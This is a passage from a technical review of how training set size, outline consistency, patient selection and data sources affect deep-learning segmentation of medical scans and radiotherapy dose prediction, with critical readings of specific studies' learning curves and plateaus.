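Lesions, which are areas of damaged or diseased tissue, vary in location, size and number from patient to patient, whereas the brainstem is in roughly the same place in everyone. Narayana and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Learning-Based Neural Tissue Segmentation of MRI in Multiple Sclerosis*, measured both kinds of target in the same 1,008 patients, using 16 training set sizes. With 10 volumes, the network reached a Dice score of 0.87 on the brain's grey matter and 0.91 on the fluid around it, but 0.00 on the lesions. With 800 volumes, the scores were 0.94, 0.96 and 0.86. Narayana and colleagues put the minimum for adequate lesion outlines at 50 volumes. An automated pipeline produced their reference outlines, and two experts checked them. Software applies the same rules every time, so a network may need fewer patients to learn its outlines than to learn those of a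 group of clinicians.

Gottlich and colleagues found a similar gap between organ and tumour. They used 350 patients for CT and 350 for MRI, with 50 of each for testing, and defined the plateau as the point where the fitted curve comes within 0.01 of its ceiling. Healthy kidney on CT reached the plateau at 54 scans, a count that includes the fifth of the scans each network used for validation. Because the smallest training set had 50 scans, this result is best read as "about 50 or fewer". For tumours on MRI, the plateau was at 389 scans, more than in any training set they tried.

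Differences between the scans explain some of this. Tumour brightness varied about seven times as much on MRI as on CT. The CT volumes were also cropped around the kidneys, which made the task easier, and the MRI tumours were smaller on average. Tumour size also made a large difference within CT. For the smallest quarter of CT tumours, the fitted curve flattened only at 378 scans, at a Dice score of 0.71, compared with 0.84 for all CT tumours.

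More recently, Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai (2026), in *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net*, extended the range by training on 218, 436 and 655 patients with old strokes, each set containing the smaller ones. They tested the networks on two outside collections of 228 and 204 patients. The gains beyond a few hundred patients were modest, and very small lesions remained difficult. The best networks agreed with the reference outlines about as well as two human experts agree with each other (a reliability of roughly 0.72 for old strokes), and many of the apparent failures they inspected turned out to be flaws in the human outlines. The remaining gap to a perfect score may thus have little to do with the number of patients. But because the smallest set had 218 patients, the study doesn't cover the steep part of the curve, where most research groups work.

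### One pancreas curve, three answers

The pancreas is a hard organ to outline. It fills less than 0.5% of an abdominal CT volume, its shape varies a lot between people, and its edges barely stand out. Cavicchioli, Moglia and colleagues (2024), in *Main challenges on the curation of large scale datasets for pancreas segmentation*, collected 1,300 CT scans, kept 130 for testing and trained on eleven sizes from 25 to 1,170. Their own network was a "2.5D" design, which works on slices but takes in some context from the rest of the volume. They compared it with two purely 2D networks, one of them a 2D version of nnU-Net. These are the median results for most of the sizes:

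| Training scans | 2.5D network, Dice | 2.5D network, mean surface distance (mm) | 2D nnU-Net, Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 4.07 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 1.68 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 295 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 440 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 585 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 730 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 1,170 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Cavicchioli and colleagues place the plateau at 440 scans for the 2.5D network and 585 for the 2D networks, because statistical tests found no significant improvement after those points. The 2.5D plateau falls elsewhere under other criteria. The network reaches 95% of its best Dice score, Fang's criterion, at 295 scans, having just missed it at 100. It comes within 0.01 of its best score, roughly Gottlich's criterion, at 730 scans.

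A significance test is a poor way to find a plateau because it will miss a small but real improvement if there are too few test patients. The test used here also treats the results for different training sizes as if they came from different patients, although they all come from the same 130. A paired test, which compares results within each patient, would probably have detected improvement at larger training sizes.

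Annotating the whole collection took 938 hours, including 80 hours of training for the annotators, and each scan took about 40 minutes. Going from 440 to 1,170 scans took roughly 480 hours of outlining, raised the Dice score by 0.02 and moved the average boundary 0.13 mm closer to the expert's. That time might be better spent on the head of the pancreas, where most pancreatic cancers arise and where the shape varies most. The Dice score there rose from 0.64 with 25 scans to 0.85 with 1,170, while in the tail it rose from 0.78 to 0.89.

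The curve had the same shape on 74 scans from a public collection, so the flattening was not limited to the hospitals that supplied the training data.

### Why the plateaus disagree

Side by side, the studies give plateaus from 40 patients to nearly 600:

| Study | Target | Training sizes | Where the curve flattens | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Head-and-neck organs, CT | 11 sizes, up to at least 800 | 40; lenses and optic nerves 200 | 95% of best Dice |
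| Henderson and colleagues | Three types of head-and-neck organ, CT | 25 to 1,000 | 250 | Little further gain in surface distance |
| Gottlich and colleagues | Kidney | 50 to 300 | CT 54, MRI 122 | Within 0.01 of fitted Dice ceiling |
| Gottlich and colleagues | Kidney tumour | 50 to 300 | CT about 125, MRI 389 | Within 0.01 of fitted Dice ceiling |
| Cavicchioli and colleagues | Pancreas, CT | 25 to 1,170 | 440 (2.5D), 585 (2D) | No further significant gain |
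| Truzman and colleagues | Old strokes, MRI | 218 to 655 | A few hundred | Modest further gain on outside data |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the last column and between organs and lesions, and the choice of score adds to it. Edge errors barely lower the Dice score of a large organ, so its curve flattens early. In the pancreas results, going from 100 to 1,170 scans raised the Dice score by only five points but cut the mean surface distance almost in half. For this reason, Henderson and colleagues criticise Fang's study for relying on Dice scores alone. In radiotherapy, edge accuracy matters most because the dose can drop sharply within a few millimetres.

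The number of scans at which accuracy levels off also depends on the network. When Gottlich and colleagues ran nnU-Net on a public set of kidney tumour scans, the fitted curve flattened at 177 scans for the 2D version and 440 for the 3D version. That doesn't make the 2D version the better choice for a small study, because its best score was 0.67, against 0.84 for the 3D version, and a network with a lower ceiling reaches it with fewer scans. The 177 figure may also be unreliable, because the fitted ceiling for the 2D version was 0.76, well above its best score. In the pancreas study, by contrast, the 2D networks flattened later than the 2.5D one.

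Network design matters most when there are only a few dozen patients. The 2.5D network beat the 2D nnU-Net by 24 Dice points with 25 pancreas scans, but by only two with 1,170 scans. Ensembles also help most on small datasets. Gottlich and colleagues used a majority vote of five networks at every dataset size, so their accuracy curves probably start higher and flatten sooner than those of single networks would.

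### Consistent outlines

The quality of the outlines is the remaining source of disagreement. Henderson, Vasquez Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising a 3D convolutional neural network*, designed a network for a public set of 34 head-and-neck scans, each outlined by two doctors. In each round of cross-validation, the network trained on only 24 of the scans. They gave it three versions of every scan, with the contrast set for soft tissue, for bone and for brain, and found that heavy augmentation was essential. For the jaw, the parotid glands and the spinal cord, the network's outlines differed from the first doctor's by about as much as the second doctor's did. Only its brainstem outlines were significantly worse, with a 95th percentile Hausdorff distance of 3.4 mm, against 2.5 mm between the doctors.

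The experiment with 25 to 1,000 scans trained this same network on unedited outlines that clinicians had drawn during routine treatment. Its plateau at 250 scans may therefore be partly due to the outlines. Henderson, Vasquez Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate segmentation of head and neck radiotherapy CT scans with 3D CNNs*, tested the effect of consistent outlines. They trained one version on 34 consistently outlined scans and another on 185 less consistently outlined scans, and the version trained on 34 was far better. On 12 external patients outlined by five experts, it stayed within the range of disagreement between the experts. The external test was needed because cross-validation alone would have been unfair to the larger set, where inconsistent outlines spoil the scoring as well as the training.

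Adding patients will make up for disagreement between clinicians if it is random, with one drawing an outline a little too wide and the next a little too tight, because the errors average out. It will not help if clinicians follow different rules, for example about where an organ ends, because the network learns a compromise between the rules.

Olsson, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Autosegmentation based on different-sized training datasets of consistently-curated volumes*, studied the rectum, whose upper and lower ends are a matter of convention. One person redrew the rectum in 624 prostate cancer patients according to a single guideline. Olsson and colleagues then retrained a commercial program on 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these patients and tested it on 299 others. The Dice scores against the redrawn outlines were 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89. The original program, trained on 891 patients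 from several institutions, scored 0.87, the same as the program retrained on 64 consistently outlined patients.

That comparison somewhat overstates how well the small sets do. The original program had learned a different lower end for the rectum, which lowered its score against the new guideline. If the retrained versions started from its weights, they also benefited from the 891 patients used to train it. Some of the authors work for the company that sells the program. Adding patients made little practical difference in any case, as the average dose to the rectum was 24.4 Gy with the 32-patient version and 24.2 Gy with the 256-patient one.

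Olsson and colleagues also scored every version against the original clinical outlines of the same 299 patients. The version trained on 256 patients had a significantly smaller Hausdorff distance than each version trained on fewer when measured against the redrawn outlines, but none of these differences was significant when measured against the clinical ones. Messy test outlines can make a learning curve look flat while the network is still improving.

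### Forecasting how many patients a study needs

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025) made the latest attempt to turn learning curves into a planning tool in *Deep learning for deep learning performance*. They trained a second, small neural network to predict the curve, rather than choosing a formula for it in advance. They used a long short-term memory network, a type designed for sequences.

They first produced curves for the forecaster to learn from. For polyps in photographs of the bowel, they trained 200 U-Nets, using four depths on each of 50 subsets of 700 images. For gliomas, a type of brain tumour, they trained two depths on 20 subsets of 258 MRI patients. The forecaster then used the Dice scores for the smaller subsets to predict those for the larger ones. One version predicted only the next score, always from the true earlier scores. Another used its own predictions as input and continued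 to the end of the curve.

The best version of Lee and colleagues' forecaster was wrong by 0.0067 on average for the polyps and 0.0153 for the gliomas. The paper's discussion puts the error below 0.007 for both tasks, which contradicts its tables. The glioma error is larger than the 0.01 margin that Gottlich and colleagues used to define a plateau, so the forecast is too imprecise to locate a glioma plateau by that definition. Lee and colleagues compared their forecaster with a straight line, which is easy to beat when the true curve bends, but not with the inverse power law or the exponential plateau.

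They also report that the gains levelled off after about 80% of the training data in both tasks, and take this as a sign that a moderate amount of good data is often enough. But 80% is 560 images in one task and about 206 patients in the other, and it would be a strange coincidence if more data stopped helping at the same fraction of the available data in both. Going from 80% to 100% of any dataset adds only a quarter more data. If accuracy follows an inverse power law with c = 0.5, that closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to the ceiling, which looks flat on a graph, while doubling the dataset would close almost 30%.

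A group with 40 patients can only measure the curve at sizes below 40, where Lee and colleagues saw scores fluctuate most, depending on the random starting weights and on which cases fell into each subset. Whether it uses a forecaster or a fitted formula, the group must therefore estimate where accuracy levels off from the steepest and noisiest part of the curve. Drawing several subsets of each size would make the estimate more stable, and ten more patients with careful outlines would allow the group to test it.

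## How much depends on which patients are in the training set?

A learning curve shows the accuracy to expect on average from, say, 30 patients, but a particular group of 30 may give a better or worse result. With only five patients, one random group can produce a network twice as accurate as another. With about 50, the average score for a large organ hardly changes from group to group, but the choice of patients still affects how well the network performs on unusual cases, and sometimes whether it works at all on another hospital's scans.

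### Forty-five networks for one childhood tumour

Wilms tumour is a kidney cancer of young children. Buser, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *The feasibility of training nnU-Net to segment pediatric Wilms tumor*, trained nnU-Net to outline it on MRI scans taken before surgery, because surgeons use the outlines to build three-dimensional models. The scans came from 56 children at the Dutch national centre for childhood cancer. Three observers each outlined some of the tumours, and a radiologist reviewed every outline.

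The experiment had four steps:

1. The team set aside 11 children for testing and kept the other 45 for training.
2. They drew five of the 45 at random and trained a network on them from scratch.
3. They added five more children to the first five, trained a new network from scratch, and went on in steps of five up to all 45. This gave nine networks.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 five times with different random draws, which gave 45 networks, and tested every network on the same 11 children.

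For each network they took the median Dice score of the 11 test children, and then the median of the five repetitions.

| Training children | Median Dice score | Distance from a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 45 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Increasing the training set from 40 to 45 children (12.5%) raised the Dice score by only two points, from 0.89 to 0.91, but this cut the gap to a perfect score by 18%. The paper rounds its scores to two decimals, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 9% to 26%. Buser and colleagues defined a plateau as a gain of less than 0.01 from one step to the next, and they did not reach one.

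With five training children, the result depended heavily on which five. The middle half of the repetitions ranged from 0.28 to 0.61, which leaves out the best and worst of the five. With 45 children the range was only 0.91 to 0.92, but all five repetitions used the same 45, so they differed only in random elements of the training, such as the starting weights. The narrow range therefore doesn't show that the choice of patients stops mattering at 45. Even at 40 children, any two repetitions had at least 35 in common. The spread that the paper gives for 10 children doesn't fit its own median, so the study can't show how quickly the choice of patients matters less as the training set grows.

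### Drawing 56 scans from 2,840

Measuring how much the choice of patients matters requires a pool much larger than the training set. In *Quality versus quantity of training datasets for artificial intelligence–based whole liver segmentation*, Castelo, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) drew 56 scans at random, eight times, from 2,840 abdominal CT scans with outlined livers. They trained nnU-Net on each draw and tested all eight networks on 249 other scans. The mean Dice scores ranged from 0.955 to 0.964, so for a large organ with a clear edge, the choice of patients changed the score by less than one Dice point.

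The networks trained on the two worst draws fell behind mainly on a minority of the test scans. According to Castelo and colleagues, these draws happened to lack unusual scans, such as those with the streaks that metal causes on CT. More than a fifth of the test scans showed probes that doctors had placed in the liver to destroy tumours, so the gap in the training data affected the results. On a test set without such scans, the eight networks' scores might have been even closer.

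Castelo and colleagues then used the best of the eight draws to represent 56 scans in their comparison with larger training sets. A typical group of 56 would probably do slightly worse than that comparison suggests.

### The children a median hides

The median score of 0.91 in the Wilms tumour study covers very different children. One had a large, clearly defined tumour, and a network trained on only five others already scored 0.85 on it. Three of the 11 test children did much worse than the rest:

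| Test child | Tumour volume | Best Dice score in the first repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 7 | 3.4 ml | 0.68 |
| Patient 8 | 7.0 ml and 8.0 ml, one in each kidney | 0.00 |
| Patient 11 | 12.1 ml | 0.84 |

None of the 45 networks found any part of the tumours in patient 8, who had them in both kidneys. These tumours were far smaller than the study's median of 324 ml and about as bright on MRI as the kidney tissue around them. Six of the 45 training children also had tumours in both kidneys, so a few examples of the condition were not enough.

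The median of 11 scores is the sixth highest, and the five below it could all be zero without changing it. The mean is more sensitive, since one complete failure among 11 patients lowers it by about 0.08. The number of patients above or below a useful score is the most informative figure, and Buser and colleagues report it too. They took 0.80 as their reference level because human observers agree with each other about that well on this tumour. The median passed 0.80 with 10 training children, but the number of test children above 0.80 peaked at nine of 11, which took between 30 and 45 training children depending on the repetition. Finding at least some tumour in 10 of the 11 took between 15 and 35.

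This matters for safety because surgeons especially need a good model when a child has tumours in both kidneys and they have to save as much healthy kidney as they can. A doctor who knows there is a tumour is likely to notice an empty outline, but a partial miss is harder to spot. It may also barely lower the Dice score, because Buser and colleagues calculated one score per child, even for children with two tumours. If a network outlined a 300 ml tumour in one kidney perfectly and missed an 8 ml tumour in the other, the child's score would be 0.99. In radiotherapy, a tumour missing from the outline would also be left out of the target.

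Small tumours also caused the worst failures in *Deep learning for automated segmentation of central cartilage tumors on MRI*, where the three patients who scored below 0.5 all had tumours of 5.1 ml or less.

A high score for a whole organ can also mask failures on individual slices. Castelo and colleagues scored each slice of the liver separately as well as the whole organ. Going from 56 to 710 training scans raised the mean score for whole livers only from 0.961 to 0.971, but the number of slices on which the network missed the liver completely fell from 215 to 59, out of 14,082. Many of these slices were probably at the top or bottom of the organ, where only a sliver of liver is visible.

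More small tumours in the training set might not solve the problem. Truzman and colleagues trained one network on 319 old strokes of less than 5 ml and another on 336 larger ones. In cross-validation, the first network scored 0.57 on small strokes. The second, trained without any small strokes, still scored 0.54 on them. The first scored only 0.07 on large strokes. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from the small size of the target.

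### The odds of missing a rare case

A small training set may contain no example at all of an unusual kind of patient. If a share p of all patients has some feature, the chance that N randomly chosen patients include nobody with it is

chance of no example = (1 − p)^N

| Share of patients with the feature | 20 training patients | 50 training patients | 100 training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
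| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

In the Wilms tumour study, a random draw of five of the 45 training children had a 47% chance of including none with tumours in both kidneys. A draw of 10 still had a 20% chance. Patient 8 shows that even several examples may not be enough.

Buser and colleagues doubt that a team should try to cover every rare presentation. When patients are few, each unusual child takes a place that a more typical one could have filled. Unforeseen presentations also keep turning up. In a later trial of their software in clinical use, they met a Wilms tumour in the ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder, a possibility they had not considered during development. They would rather state clearly which patients the network is meant for and have a person check the others.

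That plan is sensible if someone can recognise the difficult patients in advance. For Wilms tumours, a small volume would be a useful warning sign. But a team has to see failures before it can find such a sign, and it will see only the common failures in a test on 11 children.

### Choosing patients on purpose

A team with 100 unlabelled scans and time to outline 12 can choose the 12 rather than pick them at random. In *From Cold Start to Active Learning*, Levy, Assayag and colleagues (2026) used software to choose images before any had been outlined. A network that other researchers had trained on 1.35 million medical images converted each new image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. The software grouped the images, took the most typical one from each group, and then added images that differed as much as possible from those already picked.

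Levy and colleagues ran the comparison 11 times on a collection of chest X-rays. Networks trained on 12 random images scored 0.893 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Networks trained on 12 images chosen by the software averaged 0.952, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The median for the random sets was nearly as high, at 0.948. The random results fit ten ordinary runs and one that scored about 0.4, so choosing the images deliberately seems to have helped mainly by avoiding a very bad random set.

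Choosing the training images with software didn't always beat choosing them at random. With 15 images from another X-ray collection, random choice did just as well (0.933 against 0.931). For structures in brain MRI, the software's first selection never gained more than one Dice point over random choice. The test images also changed from run to run, which accounts for some of the spread.

Random sampling can also leave out a whole organ. When Lüth and colleagues trained networks on patches from random positions in the scans, some scored 0 on small organs such as the adrenal glands because hardly any patch contained them. Directing a third of the patches towards the labelled structures prevented this.

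### Thirty-six patients from four sources

Patients from one source can differ from those of another in their diseases, their scans and the way experts outlined them. *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem* compared sources while keeping the amount of data the same. The team took 36 patients and 3,393 slices from each of three public research collections, and the same numbers from the everyday work of the university hospital in Vienna. They trained four network designs on each set to outline the lungs on CT. With the same training and test data, the designs differed by at most two Dice points. The source of the patients made a larger difference, as the scores of the U-Net show:

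| Source of the 36 training patients | 20 random patients from the Vienna hospital | 20 patients from the VESSEL12 collection | All 62 test patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna hospital | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LTRC | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| LCTSC | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| VISCERAL | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The paper credits the result to the diversity of the hospital's patients, whose conditions ranged from fibrosis to injuries. But more than half of the 62 test patients came from the same hospital, so the test also favoured its training set. On VESSEL12, a public collection that none of the networks had trained on, networks trained on the four sources performed almost equally well, though VESSEL12 may be too easy to reveal a difference. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that 36 patients from a hospital's own routine work prepare a network for that hospital better than 36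 patients from a research collection.

The experts' outlining rules explain part of the difference. Many public outlines leave out dense areas such as tumours and fluid, and networks trained on them learn to leave those areas out too. The rules also affect the scoring. On test patients from LCTSC, the network trained on Vienna patients scored 0.93 and the one trained on LCTSC scored 0.97, largely because the LCTSC outlines exclude dense areas that the Vienna network included.

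A further test used 318 lung cancer patients from another public collection and measured how much of each tumour lay inside the network's outline of the lung. The U-Net trained on 36 Vienna patients covered 53% of the tumour on average, and less than 5% in 46 patients. An existing network, trained on 743 cases, mostly from LTRC, did about the same, covering 50% on average and less than 5% in 48 patients. Training on a larger Vienna set of 231 patients, which included hand-picked severe cases, raised the average to 60% and cut the number of patients below 5% to 37. Faulty tumour outlines in 23 of the 318 patients account for some of the misses. These differences in tumour coverage barely change the Dice score of the whole lung, because most tumours take up little of its volume.

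### One cohort or eleven

Fletcher, DeCarli and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Net Learning Can Achieve Production-Level Brain Segmentation*, had enough data to vary the number of people and the number of sources separately when training a network to outline the space inside the skull on MRI. They had 11 training cohorts, each with 74 to 2,849 participants from one imaging study. They trained the network 42 times, on one, two, four, eight or all 11 cohorts, and tested it each time on the same 939 people.

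| Cohorts in the training set | Median Dice score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.977 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 0.985 | 0.004 |

The median hardly moved, because the skull gives this target a clear border. The spread shrank eightfold, so there were far fewer bad outlines. Training on a single cohort of more than 2,000 people gave no tighter spread than training on a single cohort of 74. With the total held at about 2,000 people, eight cohorts gave a visibly tighter spread than two or four. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the variety of cohorts matters more than the number of people.

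The two largest cohorts used 16 and 11 scanner models, so varied equipment alone didn't make a single cohort sufficient. The cohorts also differed in average age, from 49 to 93 years, and in how the studies set up their scans.

The study's design somewhat favours varied training sets. Of the 939 test people, 784 came from the same 11 cohorts as the training data, so adding a cohort to the training set meant that more of the test people came from a cohort the network had seen. The training procedure also took one scan from each cohort in turn, regardless of cohort size. A team with 60 patients from one hospital and 10 from another could do the same to keep the larger group from dominating training.

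### Training in one hospital, testing in another

Most research groups don't test their network on data from elsewhere. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the studies included an external test, and scores were typically lower on external data than on internal data. *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* describes the same shortage of external tests for the salivary glands.

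In recent external tests, the performance of networks trained on fewer than 100 cases has ranged from almost no loss to complete failure. Castelo and colleagues' network, trained on 56 liver scans, scored 0.961 on the full test set, most of which came from its own hospital, and 0.960 on 30 scans from a public collection. However, the average 95th percentile Hausdorff distance worsened from 4.6 to 9.6 mm, and the share of slices on which the network missed the liver completely rose from 1.5% to 2.9%.

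In *Deep-learning segmentation of the substantia nigra from multiparametric MRI*, Lillebostad, Njølstad and colleagues (2025) had a much harder target, a small structure deep in the brain that loses cells in Parkinson's disease. They trained a network on 56 people from a Norwegian cohort and tested it on 26 others from the same cohort, 27 people from Canada, and 22 from PPMI, an international multi-site Parkinson's study. The Canadian team used almost the same scanning protocol, but on a different manufacturer's scanner.

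| Test group | People | Dice score, mild augmentation | Dice score, strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 26 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| Canada | 27 | 0.007 | 0.671 |
| PPMI | 22 | 0.36 | 0.651 |

On Norwegian scans, the network agreed with the radiologist's outlines slightly better than a second human observer did (0.698). On most of the Canadian scans it didn't find the structure and marked small bright spots elsewhere, a problem that no test on Norwegian patients, however large, would have revealed. An older method, which stretches a labelled template brain to fit each scan, scored 0.58 on the Canadian scans.

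Lillebostad and colleagues then made the augmentation much stronger, adding artificial movement blur, noise, uneven brightness and shape distortions. This barely changed the score on the Norwegian scans and greatly improved it on the Canadian ones. The Canadian result is probably somewhat too favourable, because they chose the new augmentation after seeing that the Canadian scans had uneven brightness, so those scans were no longer an independent test. The person who outlined the Canadian scans had also worked on the training outlines, whereas a radiologist supplied the reference outlines for the Norwegian test. Errors in millimetres also remained larger in Canada, where the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance was 7.7 mm, compared with 1.7 mm in Norway.

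The kind of scan probably explains much of the difference between the liver and brain results. CT numbers have a fixed scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000, so a liver looks similar on any scanner. MRI brightness has no such scale and varies with the machine and its settings. No group of patients from a single scanner contains those differences, but augmentation that varies the brightness can imitate some of them.

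Truzman and colleagues saw a network fail just as completely with a much larger training set. They trained nnU-Net on MRI scans of 228 people from one research cohort, all with language problems after a stroke in the left half of the brain. Its median Dice score on two other collections was 0.002. A network trained on 218 people from a collection that pools 33 cohorts scored 0.739 on outside data. The two networks were tested on partly different patients, but that can't explain a gap this large.

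The single cohort had damage only on the left side, but that wasn't the cause. Truzman and colleagues trained a network on 205 patients from the pooled collection whose strokes were also all on the left, and it scored 0.744. The single cohort's scans were noisier, and the expert had drawn the outlines on a different type of MRI image from the one the network received. Either difference could have contributed, but no experiment separated them.

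External scores can also be misleadingly high. The network for cartilage tumours scored 0.748 per patient at its own centre and 0.828 at another, but the test at the second centre used one slice per patient and left out slices where a tumour ends and slices without a tumour.

### A few patients from the new hospital

If a network does badly at a new hospital, a team can train it on more patients from the original source or add some from the new hospital. A master's thesis from Utrecht, *Learning Curves for Auto-contouring of Head and Neck Tumors*, compared the two, using a public collection of CT and PET scans as the source and a private hospital collection as the target. Adding source patients brought limited gains on the target patients, but adding a small number of target patients improved the scores substantially and made the learning curve more stable.

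This fits the lung study, where training on a hospital's own patients worked best for that hospital. Patients from outside still help when the training set is very small. In *Dependence of deep learning-based whole organ segmentation on training dataset size*, Huff and Weisman trained a network on 5 to 50 CT scans from two public collections and tested it on 43 scans from a third. Its outlines of five abdominal organs improved as the training set grew, although some levelled off before the set reached 50 scans.

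A hospital that has outlines for a few of its own patients and access to other hospitals' data also has to decide which outside patients to include. *TAVO* (2026) presents software that makes this choice for tumour outlines. It favours outside cases that resemble the target hospital's patients and would push the network's weights in a similar direction, while keeping some variety among them. Networks trained on the target patients plus these selected cases could do better than networks trained on the target patients plus every available outside case, with substantially fewer outside cases. No single fixed rule for choosing cases was best for every hospital and every number of cases.

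According to *TAC* (2026), two outside cases that look equally relevant can differ in their estimated usefulness for training, and the estimates change depending on which few target patients experts have outlined. Its method therefore first selects the target patients to outline, then uses their outlines to choose the outside cases.

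## How many patients does dose prediction need?

A few dozen patients can be enough to train a useful dose-prediction network if they have the same cancer and their plans were all made with one consistent method. But accuracy may keep improving beyond 1,000 patients. Adding patients can make predictions worse when the plans differ in style or beam direction.

### From outlines to a dose map

A dose-prediction network receives several volumes, called channels, that line up voxel by voxel. One channel may hold the CT scan. Each of the others usually marks one structure, with 1 inside the outline and 0 outside, and a target's channel often holds the prescribed dose instead of 1. Wang, Maniscalco and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced dose prediction for head and neck cancer artificial intelligence‐driven radiotherapy*, used 45 channels, three for targets and 42 for organs at risk. Some networks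 don't use the CT scan. The network in *Dose Prediction with Deep Learning for Prostate Cancer Radiation Therapy* (Norouzi Kandalan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) received only the outlines of the target, bladder, rectum, hip bones and body. A dose-prediction network therefore learns, in large part, how the shapes and positions of these structures determine the dose.

The network predicts a dose for every voxel, and the loss is typically the average squared difference from the dose in the reference plan. Researchers usually report an average voxel error, mean and maximum doses, and several dose-volume metrics, which are single points on the dose-volume histogram. For example, D95 is the dose that at least 95% of a structure receives, and V20 is the share of an organ that receives at least 20 Gy.

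Voxel errors from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on which voxels each study includes. If a network is wrong by 3 Gy in the 40% of the body nearest the target and by 0.2 Gy everywhere else, its mean absolute error is 1.3 Gy over the whole body but 3 Gy near the target. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues point out that studies also differ in voxel size, cropping and dose scaling. They add that a better prediction doesn't guarantee a better treatment. In an earlier comparison of prediction models, the correlation between a model's prediction score and the quality of the resulting plans was only 0.5 to 0.62.

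### One patient, several good plans

A patient has no single true dose distribution, because planners weigh tumour coverage against organ sparing differently and a physician could approve any of several plans. The reference dose therefore reflects a choice as well as the physics of radiation, whereas an organ has one true boundary even if experts disagree about where to draw it.

This puts a floor under the error. If a network trains on squared error, then for a given anatomy its average error against the plans that hospitals might have made is

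expected squared error = (prediction − average of the possible doses)² + variance of the possible doses

Adding patients can shrink only the first term. Suppose half of all planners would give a salivary gland 20 Gy and the other half 30 Gy. The best prediction is 25 Gy, which is 5 Gy away from every real plan however many patients the network trains on. The prediction may also be a plan that nobody would want. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues explain that averaging over acceptable plans blurs the dose and flattens the steep drop between the target and the healthy tissue beside it.

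Beam directions add to the variation. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) uses beams of varying intensity, often from a few fixed directions, and each beam deposits a lower dose in the tissue it crosses on its way to the target. Proton dose depends even more on beam direction. Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *DoseBridge* that the beam arrangement cannot be worked out from the anatomy alone. A network that isn't given the arrangement has to infer it from the usual practice of the hospital that supplied the training plans.

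### Calculating a dose is a different task

Papers often use "dose prediction" for two different jobs, and Weibel criticises the literature for confusing them in *Fast and Clinically Relevant Radiotherapy Dose Estimation with Deep Learning*. One of these, dose calculation, starts from a beam whose direction, shape and strength are known, and works out where its energy ends up. This has one right answer, which a detailed simulation of the radiation can supply, so it doesn't depend on the planner's preferences.

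Despite its title, Cairns's *Building a VMAT Dose Prediction Engine* describes networks for dose calculation. Cairns trained them on 2,838 short segments of treatment from only 16 patients, an average of 177 per patient, with a simulated dose for each segment. One abstract in the conference book of ESTRO (2026), the European radiotherapy society, reports simulating more segments from fewer patients, 5,940 from 11.

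Many examples from a few patients can be useful because the physics is the same in everyone. Each segment enters from a different angle, with a different opening, and passes through a different sequence of fat, muscle, bone and air. The within-patient correlation is therefore probably low, so another beam through the same patient increases the effective sample size. In dose prediction, by contrast, the network has to learn the anatomy and the planner's compromise, and each patient normally provides only one example of each.

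In a standard comparison, the dose from Cairns' better network agreed with the simulation at 98.9% of points on average, within a tolerance of 2% in dose and 2 mm in position. The result is promising, but Cairns gives the number of test patients as 14 in one place and 10 in another. Results varied most for the head and neck, which had only two training patients and the fewest segments. The number of patients still matters for dose calculation, if only because a patient with a metal implant or unusually dense lungs contains materials that the others lack.

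### Twenty to thirty plans: the rule before deep learning

Planning software learned from earlier patients well before neural networks became the dominant method. *Knowledge‐based radiation treatment planning* (Momin, Fu and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 120 publications. The older models it covers rely on measurements that researchers choose by hand, such as an organ's distance from the target or overlap with it. Most of these models predict an organ's dose-volume histogram or a few points on it. A commercial version, RapidPlan, came out in 2014.

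The usual rule of thumb for earlier dose-prediction models was that 20 to 30 past plans were enough to start. That was plausible because those models estimated only a handful of coefficients from a handful of measurements. The network of Norouzi Kandalan and colleagues has 7.9 million weights and predicts a separate dose for each voxel, so the rule doesn't carry over to it.

Later work on the older models mostly supports the rule. Kaderka, Dogan and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of model size and composition*, built models from 25, 50, 101 and 203 plans and used each to replan 39 other patients. With prescriptions of 60 to 70 Gy, the doses in the resulting plans differed by at most 1.87 Gy on average, except in the cochlea (the hearing organ). Doses from two further models, each built from a single physician's plans, differed by less than 1.10 Gy. However, the study compared finished plans,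 and the optimisation software works towards good plans whatever the prediction, which may have hidden some differences between the models.

### A curve that still rises at 1,000 patients

The largest learning curve for dose-prediction networks comes from *Deep learning dose prediction to approach Erasmus-iCycle dosimetric plan quality within seconds* (2025), by Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam, and its partners. They aimed for instantaneous planning, in which a physician can inspect and approve a dose straight after outlining instead of days later. Erasmus-iCycle, the hospital's automated planning system, made a plan for each of 1,250 prostate cancer patients.

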